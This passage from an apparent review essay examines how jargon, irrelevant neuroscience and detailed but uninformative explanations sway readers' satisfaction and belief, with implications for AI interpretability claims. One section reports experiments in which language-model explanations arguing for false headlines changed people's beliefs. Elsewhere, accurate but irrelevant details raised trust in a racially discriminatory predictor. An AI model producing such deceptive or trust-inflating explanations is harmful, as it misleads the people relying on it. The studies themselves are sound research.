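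Among these students, the good explanation scored highest without neuroscience, and adding neuroscience made little difference to the circular one. The paper gives two conflicting sets of averages. In one, the good explanation scores 0.83 alone and 0.28 with neuroscience, while the circular explanation scores −0.04 and 0.07. In the other, the good explanation scores 1.56 and 1.00, and the circular one −0.33 and −0.40. Both sets show the same pattern, but the researchers did not test it statistically. The pattern rests on a single finding, and individual classes varied so much that it became stable only after about 400 students.

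They then ran a preregistered online study, in German and English, with all 18 findings. They had hoped for 1,000 participants but got usable ratings from 430, most of whom rated one explanation of each type. On the original scale from −3 to +3, the good explanations averaged 0.89 and the circular ones 0.20.

The effect of neuroscience depended on participants' expertise, which the researchers recorded in six levels, from no high school diploma to a postdoctoral or teaching position in neuroscience or a related field. In their statistical model, neuroscience multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.7 at the lowest level and 2.0 for people with a high school diploma. It made almost no difference for people with a natural sciences degree (1.1) and lowered the odds for those with a PhD in neuroscience or a related field (0.8). These figures are smoothed estimates, because the researchers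 modelled the effect as changing steadily from one level to the next. Only 84 participants were in the top two levels.

In the 2008 study, neuroscience raised novices' ratings mainly for circular explanations, which made the novices worse at telling good explanations from bad. The online study by Väth and colleagues found no significant interaction between neuroscience and explanation quality. The model that best fitted the ratings in the 2015 study of length did not include one either, and the five replications by Michael and colleagues can't settle the matter because they report only circular explanations. There is therefore better evidence that neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying in general than that it makes people less sensitive to their quality. However, Väth and colleagues put all the neuroscience in a separate sentence, which may have weakened its ability to disguise a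 circular explanation.

They also found that ratings varied about as much between the 18 findings as between good and circular explanations. If an experiment on interpretability used only one or two claims, its results might similarly depend on which claims it used, and a result for the film-review claim might not hold for a claim about refusals.

### Liking an explanation and believing it

In the experiments on text, researchers usually present the psychological finding as a fact and ask how satisfying the explanation is, so the ratings hardly measure belief in the finding. In one replication, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) told participants that the findings came from "solid, replicable research" and that they should judge only the explanations. That experiment produced some of the largest effects.

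Irrelevant neuroscience has a much smaller effect on whether people agree with an explanation than on how satisfying they find it. In experiments where each person saw only one version, Bennett and McLaughlin found an effect of 0.28 on ratings of satisfaction, quality and how well people felt they understood, but only 0.09 on how convincing they found the material. They suggest that satisfaction is mostly a feeling about the text, whereas agreement requires people to think about what it says.

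They noticed this difference only after seeing the data, and it is partly confounded with the difference between text and images. Of the 18 experiments on convincingness, 11 were the brain-image experiments by Michael and colleagues and the one they were replicating. The other seven found effects between −0.08 and 0.12, so those 11 don't fully account for the low average, but some of those seven used images too.

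In an experiment by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014), the same people answered several kinds of question about the same news article. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to the article did not make it more convincing. It slightly raised readers' ratings of the article's quality and greatly raised their sense of having understood it (by 0.94 standard deviations), but they were no better at spotting a flaw in the study that the article described.

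Verdicts in mock trials are harder to interpret. The neuroscience in these experiments is usually evidence about the defendant, such as a brain abnormality, so it is relevant in a way that the frontal lobe sentence was not. It can also have opposite effects on the same juror, because an abnormality may make a violent offender seem less to blame but more likely to offend again. Several experiments found that such evidence makes jurors less likely to choose a death sentence over life imprisonment, where the offender stays locked up either way. Its effects on guilty verdicts and the length of prison sentences are less consistent, and a null result for either may mean that two opposing effects cancelled out.

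People may also resist neuroscience that contradicts what they already think. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave 150 Americans an article about an invented brain-scanning study. In one version, the results supposedly showed that the death penalty deters crime, and in the other that it does not. Participants rated the neuroscience more highly when the conclusion agreed with their own view. A second experiment, with 149 people and an article about whether a fetus feels pain, had the same result. Everyone read about neuroscience, so these experiments don't show whether it made the articles more persuasive, but they do show that a brain scan does not simply overrule people's opinions.

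It isn't clear how far this resistance extends to interpretability claims. Most people have no opinion about whether a single direction represents sentiment in a language model, so they have no existing belief that would make them doubt a confident description of one. Many do have opinions about whether AI systems think or feel. If a claim implies that they do, people might judge it much as the participants judged the death penalty study.

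If technical wording affects belief in interpretability claims as little as neuroscience affected agreement in these experiments, the effect would be 0.09, or about 2 points out of 100 under the assumptions of the earlier calculation. An experiment would need about 1,900 readers per version to detect it. A researcher who asked about satisfaction instead might expect an effect of 7 points and need only about 200 readers per version, but would learn very little about whether readers believed the claim.

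## Why technical terms satisfy readers who cannot follow them

Irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying, but technical language can also put readers off. *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 650 people in which jargon made text about new technologies harder to process. This led readers to resist persuasion, see more risk in the technologies and support them less. Defining the terms doesn't seem to solve the problem, since *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* reports that jargon disrupted reading even when the text included definitions.

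*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments, with 6,698 people, on when and why jargon makes an explanation more satisfying. The explanations were about chemistry, biology and the climate, so these experiments, like those on neuroscience, are only indirect evidence about interpretability claims.

### Circular and complete explanations

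In each of the first three experiments, about 735 people read three short explanations. One was about the crystals known as wine diamonds, one about the light some candy gives off when crushed, and one about a supposed link between scented candles and bladder cancer. Each person saw one explanation in plain words, one with jargon added to the plain words, and one with jargon replacing some of the plain words.

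The experiments differed in how much the text explained. In the first, the explanations were circular. The plain one about candles attributed the cancer to changes in how bladder cells replicate, and the version with added jargon specified "changing base excision repair" (one of the ways cells mend their DNA). In the second, the explanations were minimal, mentioning "physical, chemical and biological changes" without describing them. The third gave complete explanations, in which burning candles release chemicals, people ingest them, the chemicals attach to and damage genetic material, and cells then multiply out of control.

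Participants rated how satisfying and how comprehensible they found each explanation, from 1 to 7. The table shows how many points the jargon versions' ratings differed from the plain version's ("n.s." means not statistically significant).

| | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
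|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (n.s.) | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 (n.s.) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. When it replaced plain words in those explanations, readers found them more satisfying but harder to understand. In the minimal and complete explanations, adding jargon had no benefit, and using it to replace words readers could have understood did harm.

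The added jargon also made the circular explanations longer, 20 to 22 words instead of 10 to 15. Weisberg and colleagues found in 2015 that longer explanations tend to be more satisfying. But the replacement versions were as short as the plain ones and still gained 0.40 points, so length can't be the whole reason.

Circular explanations with added jargon were still less satisfying than complete explanations in plain words. The circular ones scored between 3.1 and 3.5, and the complete ones between 4.4 and 4.6. These scores are ranges because the article gives baseline ratings of 2.81 for circular explanations and 4.40 for complete ones without specifying whether they are averages for the plain version or for all three versions.

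These ratings come from separate experiments, so Cruz and Lombrozo next tested circular and complete explanations together in one experiment, with 1,014 participants and two more topics. Added jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points but made no difference to complete ones (−0.04). Weisberg, Keil and colleagues reported the same pattern for neuroscience in 2008, but Väth and colleagues did not find it in their online study.

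### Filling a gap

According to Cruz and Lombrozo, people who read a plain circular explanation notice that something is missing, such as how a candle could affect a bladder cell. If the explanation mentions base excision repair, they assume that this is the missing step, even though they don't know what it is. A complete explanation has no such gap for jargon to fill.

To test this, the researchers asked participants to rate the gaps in each explanation from 1 (no gaps) to 7 (many or large gaps). Participants saw fewer gaps in circular explanations when they included jargon, and jargon made less difference for complete explanations. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case the perception of gaps.

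In one experiment, 1,012 people read social media posts containing circular explanations. Jargon lowered the gaps they perceived in the explanations by 0.44 points. Among people who read the same kind of post, each extra point of perceived gaps went with 0.65 points less satisfaction. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect on satisfaction of 0.29 points. The direct effect, which covers any other way jargon affects satisfaction, was zero.

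The jargon in those posts was invented, whereas real terms might have given some readers information. The researchers added "hydrolysis" and "acidogenesis" to a circular explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases, and a chemist could learn something from these words because they name real stages of the process. The researchers made "dryholysis" and "egenacidosis" by rearranging the letters of the real terms, so nobody could learn anything from them.

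| | Through perceived gaps | By other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Real jargon (circular explanations only) | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Rearranged letters | 0.32 | 0.10 (n.s.) |
| Invented words in social media posts | 0.29 | 0.00 (n.s.) |

Invented words also made circular explanations more satisfying, but only about half as much as real ones did. This comparison is between different groups of people, and the experiment with posts also had a different design. Still, it suggests that part of real jargon's effect comes from something invented words lack, such as familiarity or meaning.

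The mediation analysis can't show that the perception of gaps came before satisfaction. Participants rated the two one after the other on the same page, and liking an explanation may lead someone to report fewer gaps in it, which would produce much the same numbers.

Cruz and Lombrozo also considered an alternative account, in which jargon satisfies readers by making the source of an explanation seem more expert. Jargon raised the source's perceived expertise for both circular and complete explanations, but it made only the circular ones more satisfying. Perceived expertise alone therefore can't account for the results. It could still contribute, because jargon raised it more for circular explanations, and readers may give more weight to the source when the text offers them little else to judge.

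These experiments tested only one kind of gap, a missing explanation. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that readers might also assume that jargon makes up for weak evidence or an unspecified mechanism, but they did not test this. For interpretability claims, this second possibility is more important. "Removing the feature disrupts the sentiment circuit" leaves out how the feature affects the model's answer. Some readers might assume that "circuit" refers to a route researchers have already traced. If so, technical wording would raise belief most for the claims with the least support.

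### Two remedies

If jargon satisfies readers by hiding a gap, making them notice the gap should reduce the jargon's effect. Cruz and Lombrozo tried this in two ways, both similar to the tasks that expose the illusion of explanatory depth.

In one experiment, 1,026 participants rated an explanation, answered a follow-up question about it and rated it again. They had to spend at least 30 seconds on their answer. Of these participants, 508 read circular explanations. The follow-up question about candles was how dangerous chemicals change the replication of cells, which only the complete explanation covered. In the other experiment, 512 people rated four circular explanations, two with jargon and two without, then wrote their own explanations of the same phenomena and rated the originals again.

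Average satisfaction with the circular explanations, from 1 to 7, was as follows:

| | Plain | With jargon | Advantage of jargon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the follow-up question | 2.86 | 3.82 | 0.96 |
| After the follow-up question | 3.05 | 3.59 | 0.54 |
| Before writing an explanation | 2.83 | 3.91 | 1.08 |
| After writing an explanation | 2.96 | 3.50 | 0.54 |

(These averages follow from the article's regression coefficients if the two wordings, and the two occasions, had the codes −0.5 and +0.5. The changes that the researchers report separately for the writing task fit this coding.)

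The follow-up question reduced the advantage of jargon by a little under half, and writing an explanation halved it. Higher ratings of the plain explanations contributed almost as much to the reduction after the follow-up question as lower ratings of the jargon versions did. The plain explanations were just as circular as before, so the task didn't simply make people more critical. Neither experiment had a group that rated the explanations twice without doing the task in between, so some of the change could be due to the delay or to rating the same text twice.

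The participants who wrote explanations also predicted how highly another person would rate their explanations. Before writing, their predictions were 0.83 points higher for the topics where they had read jargon. After writing, the difference was only 0.23 points. Reading jargon had apparently made them more confident that they could explain the phenomenon, and trying to explain it removed most of that added confidence.

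Only 22% of the explanations that participants wrote after reading jargon contained any jargon. This analysis covered 374 participants and excluded those who had refused to answer, copied from the internet or mentioned the original text. Another 421 people then rated the explanations. On average, they gave those with jargon 0.92 points more than those written after reading a plain text. Explanations that had lost the jargon did not score significantly higher than the plain ones (a difference of 0.14 points). An empty technical phrase may therefore impress a second audience when a reader passes it on. However, this comparison wasn't randomised, and the people who remembered the jargon may have written better explanations in other ways.

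Participants underestimated how well others would rate their explanations, whether or not they had read jargon. The researchers had expected those who read jargon to overestimate this. Among participants who read jargon but left it out of their own explanations, predictions made before writing had almost no correlation with others' ratings (0.06). Predictions made after writing were still only weakly correlated with them (0.16).

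A similar remedy for interpretability claims would be to ask people who read "the sentiment feature drives the circuit" to name the circuit's parts and explain how each affects the next. In these experiments, though, even people who had just failed to explain something still preferred the version with jargon.

### A preference for more basic sciences

In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor doubted that technical vocabulary explained the appeal of irrelevant neuroscience, because plain references to the brain had worked as well as jargon in their earlier research. They suggested instead that people prefer explanations that refer to a more basic science, one that deals with smaller parts or more fundamental processes. Neuroscience would then appeal to readers of psychology for the same reason that chemistry appeals to readers of biology.

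They arranged six sciences in order, with social science at the top, followed by psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. Each of 259 participants rated explanations of 12 phenomena, from −3 to +3. Half of the explanations were good and half were bad, and one group of participants saw versions that included irrelevant information from the next science down. (For physics, this information was about smaller particles or more fundamental forces.)

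One biological phenomenon was that male anole lizards bob their heads faster when they see another male. The good explanation was that the bobbing is a threat display against rivals. The bad one was that males seek mates and head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The chemistry versions also included the statement that aggressive behaviour is associated with higher levels of testosterone and other hormones. All the versions differed in length by at most four words.

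Explanations that referred to a more basic science scored 1.26 on average, and the others scored 1.04. The estimated effect was 0.21 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.42). Quality mattered far more, with good explanations scoring 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. In separate analyses of each science, the effect was statistically significant only for psychology (0.43). It was weaker but in the same direction for physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. It was reversed for social science, where explanations that mentioned psychology scored 0.90 and those that didn't scored 1.13.

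Later studies have failed to replicate the result. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with similar and sometimes identical materials, and could not reproduce the effect. They suggest that it may be weaker than researchers had thought and may be changing over time. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports another failure from a collection of student replications. This failure is less informative because the students also found no statistically significant difference between good and bad explanations.

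Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), who had proposed a general preference for explanations from more basic sciences, found no sign of it when they asked about it in another way. In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, they described phenomena from five sciences to 82 people and asked which method would best explain each one, such as analysing chemical composition or neural activity. Participants chose a method from the same science 58% of the time and one from a more basic science 39% of the time. When questions about neuroscience phenomena were excluded, participants chose a method from the next more basic science more often for psychology, where that science is neuroscience, than for the other sciences. The researchers still believe the general preference exists, because people usually encounter finished explanations and don't choose between methods.

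The evidence for gap-filling is stronger because the experiments were larger and the effect replicated in each new test, although all of it comes from one pair of researchers. The two accounts are hard to separate because a word like "dryholysis" sounds like chemistry, so readers may take it as a reference to a more basic science. But a general liking for basic science wouldn't explain why jargon stops helping once an explanation is complete.

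### Is it a mistake to rely on jargon?

A circular explanation can be useful if it shows readers where to look for a better one. *Circular but Suggestive* (Meyer and Keil, 2024) gives the example that vocal cords change pitch by changing the frequency of vibrations in the air. Changing pitch means changing that frequency, so the sentence contains no mechanism, but it suggests that a proper explanation will be about vibrations.

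In one study, 260 people rated how much insight such sentences gave them on a 100-point scale. Circular sentences that used the terms of a more basic science scored about 12 points higher than circular sentences that only used synonyms. Sentences that described the real mechanism, in which muscles stretch and shorten the cords, scored about 20 points higher than the ones with synonyms. In a second study with 89 people, those who found a circular sentence more insightful tended to think that it narrowed down the possible mechanisms (a correlation of 0.50) and would help them search for information (0.42).

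People who said they already knew the technical description found the sentences no less insightful. Meyer and Keil take this as preliminary evidence that readers weren't simply impressed by jargon. But only 32 of the 178 ratings came from people with that knowledge. Nobody had to search for anything, either, so the study shows only that readers thought these sentences would help.

Cruz and Lombrozo don't regard their participants as irrational for finding jargon satisfying. Nobody can master every science, and someone who doesn't understand "base excision repair" may reasonably expect that a biologist does. The term works as a placeholder for an explanation that other people could give. In their first three experiments, jargon also made participants more inclined to ask an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true, so people can be satisfied with an explanation and still want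 someone to check it.

Technical wording can also be a sign of quality, as long as it is more common in good research than in bad. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 100 sound interpretability claims use technical wording, but only 40 of 100 unsound ones do. A reader who can't assess the evidence starts out thinking that a claim is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If she sees technical wording, she should raise her estimate that the claim is sound from 50% to 67%, because 80 of the 120 technically worded claims are sound. If she sees plain wording, she should lower it to 25%, because only 20 of the 80 plainly worded claims are sound.

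Now suppose that people who make unsound claims adopt the vocabulary, until 70% of their claims use it. Technical wording then appears in 150 claims, of which 80 are sound, so it should raise the reader's estimate that a claim is sound only to 53%. Her estimate for a plainly worded claim should be 40%. Her old habit, which was a good one when she formed it, would now lead her to trust technical claims about 13 points too much and plain ones 15 points too little.

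None of this requires dishonesty, since authors may be imitating papers they admire. Cruz and Lombrozo add that language models could come to use more jargon in their explanations because people respond well to it. If so, technical wording would be an even weaker sign that the person presenting a claim understands it.

Technical terms also become a less useful sign that a claim is reliable as readers learn more about the evidence. Someone who has seen the accuracy figures in the film-review example should trust the claim more for using the word "circuit" only if, among claims with similar results, those that use such terms hold up more often. That could be true if researchers who use technical terms run their experiments more carefully, but nobody seems to have checked.

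When an experiment assigns wording at random, technical terms don't indicate whether a claim is sound, but participants don't know that. If the wording changed how much they trusted a claim, that would show that they rely on wording to judge it. Whether this reliance misleads people about published claims would depend on how often sound and unsound claims use technical terms.

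## Uninformative detail in explanations of AI decisions

Other experiments test how people respond to explanations of AI decisions that contain little useful information. These are closer to interpretability than the experiments on neuroscience or jargon because the explanations are about computer systems. But most measure trust in a model rather than in a claim about its internals, and they usually vary an explanation's content rather than its wording.

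### Placebic explanations

The idea of a placebic explanation comes from an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). Experimenters approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to use it first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and some also heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

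| Agreed to the request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

People who cite the experiment usually mean the first row. The groups in that row were very small, with 9 of 15 people agreeing when given no reason and 14 of 15 when given the empty one. For large favours, the empty reason made no difference. Langer and colleagues concluded that people grant small favours out of habit if the request has the usual form, but pay attention to the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them.

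The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counted 1,514 citations of this experiment, some of them unsceptical citations in applied journals. Folkes partly replicated it in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985). In the first of four studies, which had 82 participants, compliance depended on what the experimenter said, which suggests that people listen to the reason even at a photocopier.

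Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebic explanations, which give no real reason, in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third was told that the algorithm used these details to calculate her calorie and nutritional needs, and also saw how certain the system was about its recommendations.

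Only two of the ten people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw placebic explanations and all ten who saw real ones. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, but nobody in the group without them did. Because the groups were so small, the researchers reported the results without testing them statistically.

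The placebic text also contained some information, a promise that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation". The mother wanted to avoid salad only if doing so didn't affect her results too much, so this promise was a reason to choose salad.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether people learn anything from placebic explanations. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for various people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. During ten practice problems, everyone saw the right answer after making a choice, and two of the three groups also read a message from an "AI agent". If the right age was 70, the placebic message was that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The "actionable" message was that the person had a long lifespan and should file later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone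 then solved ten new problems without help, with a bonus for accuracy.

People who had read actionable messages were wrong by an average of 2.52 years on these problems, compared with 3.05 for those who had read placebic messages and 2.87 for those who had read none. The actionable group's error was statistically significantly lower than the placebic group's, but not than that of the group with no messages. The actionable group also earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups.

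People were about equally satisfied with the agent whichever kind of message they had read, and the results ruled out a difference of more than half a point on a seven-point scale. However, the satisfaction score averaged three statements, and two of them were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration. Someone can enjoy using a tool without thinking that it explained anything. The placebic messages scored slightly lower on how much participants said the explanations had helped them, but the experiment was too small to show whether this difference was real or negligible.

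People who saw placebic messages were also no more satisfied with the practice section than people who saw no messages, although Shymanski and colleagues had predicted that they would be. The practice section was the only part that all three groups rated. Everyone had already seen the right answers, so messages that merely repeated them may have seemed pointless.

### When a poor explanation lowers trust

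In some experiments, poor explanations reduced trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed an AI's prediction when it came with a plausible explanation that had little to do with how the AI worked. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy if its explanations made little sense to them. Papenmeier reports in a thesis that nonsensical explanations can harm trust and that sensible ones didn't persuade people to trust a bad classifier.

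*Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that these mixed results depend partly on whether people can check the AI's output. Most people have their own opinion of a song, and the Eurovision participants tended to stick to theirs. To study output that is harder to check, the researchers asked 162 people to predict whether a patient was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day somewhere in Australia, or whether water was safe to drink. An AI system then gave its own prediction. The system was actually guessing at random, and the researchers chose cases in which half of its guesses were wrong.

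One group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw explanations, for example that 86% of people with similar characteristics had a low risk of stroke. When people initially disagreed with the system, explanations roughly doubled the odds that they would switch to its answer (odds ratio 2.18, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). People who saw explanations were also more likely to say they trusted the system.

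The explanations were unfaithful, because the system guessed without using anyone's characteristics. But the figures about similar people came from real data. Someone who switched after reading that 86% of similar people were at low risk was responding to evidence about the patient, even though the researchers had selected it to support whatever the system guessed. That person was wrong to trust the system, but wasn't simply responding to the form of the explanation.

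Most readers of an interpretability claim are in a similar position to the people predicting strokes, because they can't look inside the network to check it.

### The "trust junk" experiment

Irrelevant details in an explanation can be accurate, so checking them for errors won't expose them. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested how such details affect people's opinion of an obviously unfair model. The paper uses "trust junk", a term from earlier research, for material that makes people trust a model without helping them judge it.

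The model predicted whether candidates would pass the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. In a dataset of 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, this rule was right 93.7% of the time, because most people passed. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

Eighty-three participants judged whether each of eight candidates would pass an exam. They all saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. Twenty-eight participants saw only this information, and another 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The remaining 28 saw those statistics, charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's, and short profiles of three similar candidates with their actual exam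 results. No version revealed that the model used only race and gender.

| | Less detail (two groups) | Most detail |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that agreed with the model | 69.5% | 82.6% |
| Errors that came from following the model | 75.3% | 89.3% |
| Trust in the model (total score) | 16.8 and 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (total score) | 26.4 | 34.2 |
| Rating of the model as fair across races (1 to 7) | 3.9 and 4.8 | 4.8 |

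(Where the middle column has two figures, the first is for the group with the least detail. Single figures are averages across both groups.)

People who saw the most detail agreed with the model more often and were more satisfied with the explanation than the other two groups. They also trusted the model significantly more than the people who saw the least. The second row shows over-reliance, which the researchers measured as the share of people's mistakes that came from following a wrong prediction. This share tends to rise with agreement, so it adds little information beyond the first row.

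Accuracy statistics made the model seem fairer across races, and further details didn't raise that rating again. The three groups' ratings of the model's gender bias, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly. When participants described the model in their own words, 12 of the 28 people given the least detail mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Only three of the 83 participants partly identified what the model based its predictions on, and nobody did so completely.

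People given the least detail were also the most likely to remark that important information was missing (8 out of 28). The extra detail given to others didn't include what they needed, such as how much each characteristic affected the prediction, but it made fewer people notice that this was missing. Jargon may have a similar effect in circular explanations.

The additional trust in the model's fairness was unwarranted, because none of the added details had any bearing on whether the model treated races equally. The higher agreement is harder to judge, because the actual results of similar candidates are some evidence about whether a candidate will pass. An accuracy of 93.7% also looks like a good reason to follow a model if nobody has told you that predicting a pass for everyone would be more accurate.

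The experiment was also small. With 28 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is three times the average effect of irrelevant neuroscience. Experiments this small tend to overestimate the size of any significant difference they find. This one could also easily have missed moderate effects on the three fairness questions where the groups did not differ significantly.

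The more important limitation for interpretability is that the groups saw different amounts of information, not different wordings of the same information, so the results are not evidence of a style effect. Even the effect of amount is uncertain, because the groups also saw different kinds of material. Correll and colleagues had no group that saw an equally long explanation with useful details, such as the model's predictions for each race. The results are more relevant to a research announcement that surrounds a weak claim with accurate figures about something else.

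### Longer answers and false explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024) studied how people judge a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Because people were judging whether an answer was right, this is closer to an effect on belief than the earlier finding that longer explanations of behaviour are more satisfying.

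The researchers also adjusted the explanations to reflect how likely the model's answer was to be correct, as estimated from its internal calculations. People's confidence then came closer to the model's, and they became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, an interpretability researcher who writes "may" instead of "does" can give readers useful information about the strength of the evidence.

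The explanations in these experiments were not designed to mislead, but *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations that argued for a false conclusion. 589 people rated how true statements such as news headlines were, from 1 to 5, then saw feedback from an AI and could change their ratings. One group saw only whether the AI classified the statement as true or false, while the other also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a language model now several generations old. Some of the feedback was deceptive, calling a false statement true or a true one false.

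Deceptive classifications without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, possibly in part because people who were already right had less reason to change their ratings after honest feedback.

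The researchers also checked whether each explanation, if true, would establish the AI's conclusion. Suppose that a headline reports that a city has banned bicycles. "This is true because the council outlawed cycling in the city" is a valid argument, even if the council did no such thing. "This is true because many residents complain about cyclists" is invalid, because complaints don't amount to a ban. (Both examples are invented.)

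Participants seem to have noticed invalid logic only some of the time. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after an invalid deceptive explanation than after a valid one, which is about as much as explanations had raised it on average. For true headlines, noticing the flaw should have left belief higher after an invalid explanation, but it was 0.31 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers inferred this from changes in belief and did not ask participants to identify the flaw.

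People who said they knew more about a topic weren't protected either. They believed false headlines somewhat more after reading deceptive explanations. Asking readers of an interpretability claim how much they know about neural networks might therefore be a poor way to find out who can evaluate it.

The paper begins with an imaginary chatbot that blames vaccine production for climate change, citing "lyophilization and chromatography". But the researchers did not compare technical explanations with plain ones. The deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs by giving them apparent facts, rather than through their style.

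### Explanations that may have informed people

An explanation that raises trust may also have taught people something. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts of what influenced the predictions of seven AI models for tasks such as assessing credit risk and finding faulty circuit boards. Each person saw every chart on its own and with a text, written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, that described the chart and how to read it. With the text, people's average agreement that they understood how the model worked rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their average trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

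Some of this trust may have been warranted, because several of the charts are hard to read without instructions. One used position and colour to show how every input affected every prediction in a dataset. The two charts that people felt they understood least without the text gained the most from it (0.41 and 0.53 points), while the one they understood best gained only 0.19. People who rarely used tools for explaining AI also gained more than those who used them often.

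However, false confidence could produce the same pattern. People who start with a low rating have more room to raise it, and those with little experience may be less able to tell whether they have understood. Almost all of the gain in trust (0.24 of the 0.26 points) was associated with the gain in felt understanding, but this is consistent with both interpretations. Truss and colleagues mention both, but they did not test whether anyone could read the charts correctly, predict what the models would do or spot a mistake.

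The texts contained instructions for reading the charts, but the researchers' prompt also told GPT-5.6 Sol to include accuracy improvements from the original studies where it could. People who read the text about circuit boards therefore learned that heatmaps had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. This is a good reason to think the heatmaps are useful, whether or not the text made them easier to understand.

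Other features of the experiment make the gains hard to interpret. Every participant saw each chart both with and without the text, and effects were larger in the neuroscience experiments that used this kind of comparison. Participants also spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, which was not a statistically significant difference, so they may have skimmed the text or looked at the chart for less time.

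A third version with a placebic text of the same length, a control that Eiband and colleagues recommended in 2019, would make the gains easier to interpret. Including some models that deserve little trust would also help, because an informative text should lower people's trust in those models, whereas an empty but reassuring one might raise trust in good and bad models alike.

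## Mental and mechanical words for AI systems

Two descriptions of an AI system can be equally detailed and differ only in vocabulary. Mental wording describes a system as if it had thoughts, feelings or intentions, as in "The model thinks this review is positive." Mechanical wording describes a machine carrying out operations, as in "The program computes a positive score for this review."

Neuroscience language can suggest both a mind and a mechanism. A reader told that "the model's neurons fire when it reads praise" may imagine a mind, because she associates neurons with brains. She may also assume that someone measured a mechanism, because she associates firing neurons with electrodes and scanners. The "workspace" that a July 2026 paper described in Claude has the same double meaning.

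Psychology and AI have shared some mental words for decades. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) gives the example of "reward". Early psychological research on learning from rewards influenced AI algorithms, and neuroscientists then used those algorithms to explain the activity of dopamine neurons. Specialists could share the word without confusing brains with programs, but other readers may not make that distinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that phrases like "artificial brain" strongly influence people's expectations, and recommends describing only the capacities a system has demonstrated. Neither paper tested how readers respond. Several experiments have tested this for descriptions of AI systems, though not for interpretability claims.

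### Choosing between two products

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between invented AI products in eight pairs, such as two legal aids or two drones. Each product had a short human-like description and a short plain one. Each human-like description used four or five expressions of one kind, presenting the product as thinking, acting independently, communicating or having biological traits.

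The biological versions are the closest to neuroscience style. For a legal aid called Judy, the human-like text used the phrase "Judy's brain, whose digital neurons digest all data", while the plain text used "Judy's CPU, whose algorithms process all data". The plain text also replaced "neural networks" with "weighted networks".

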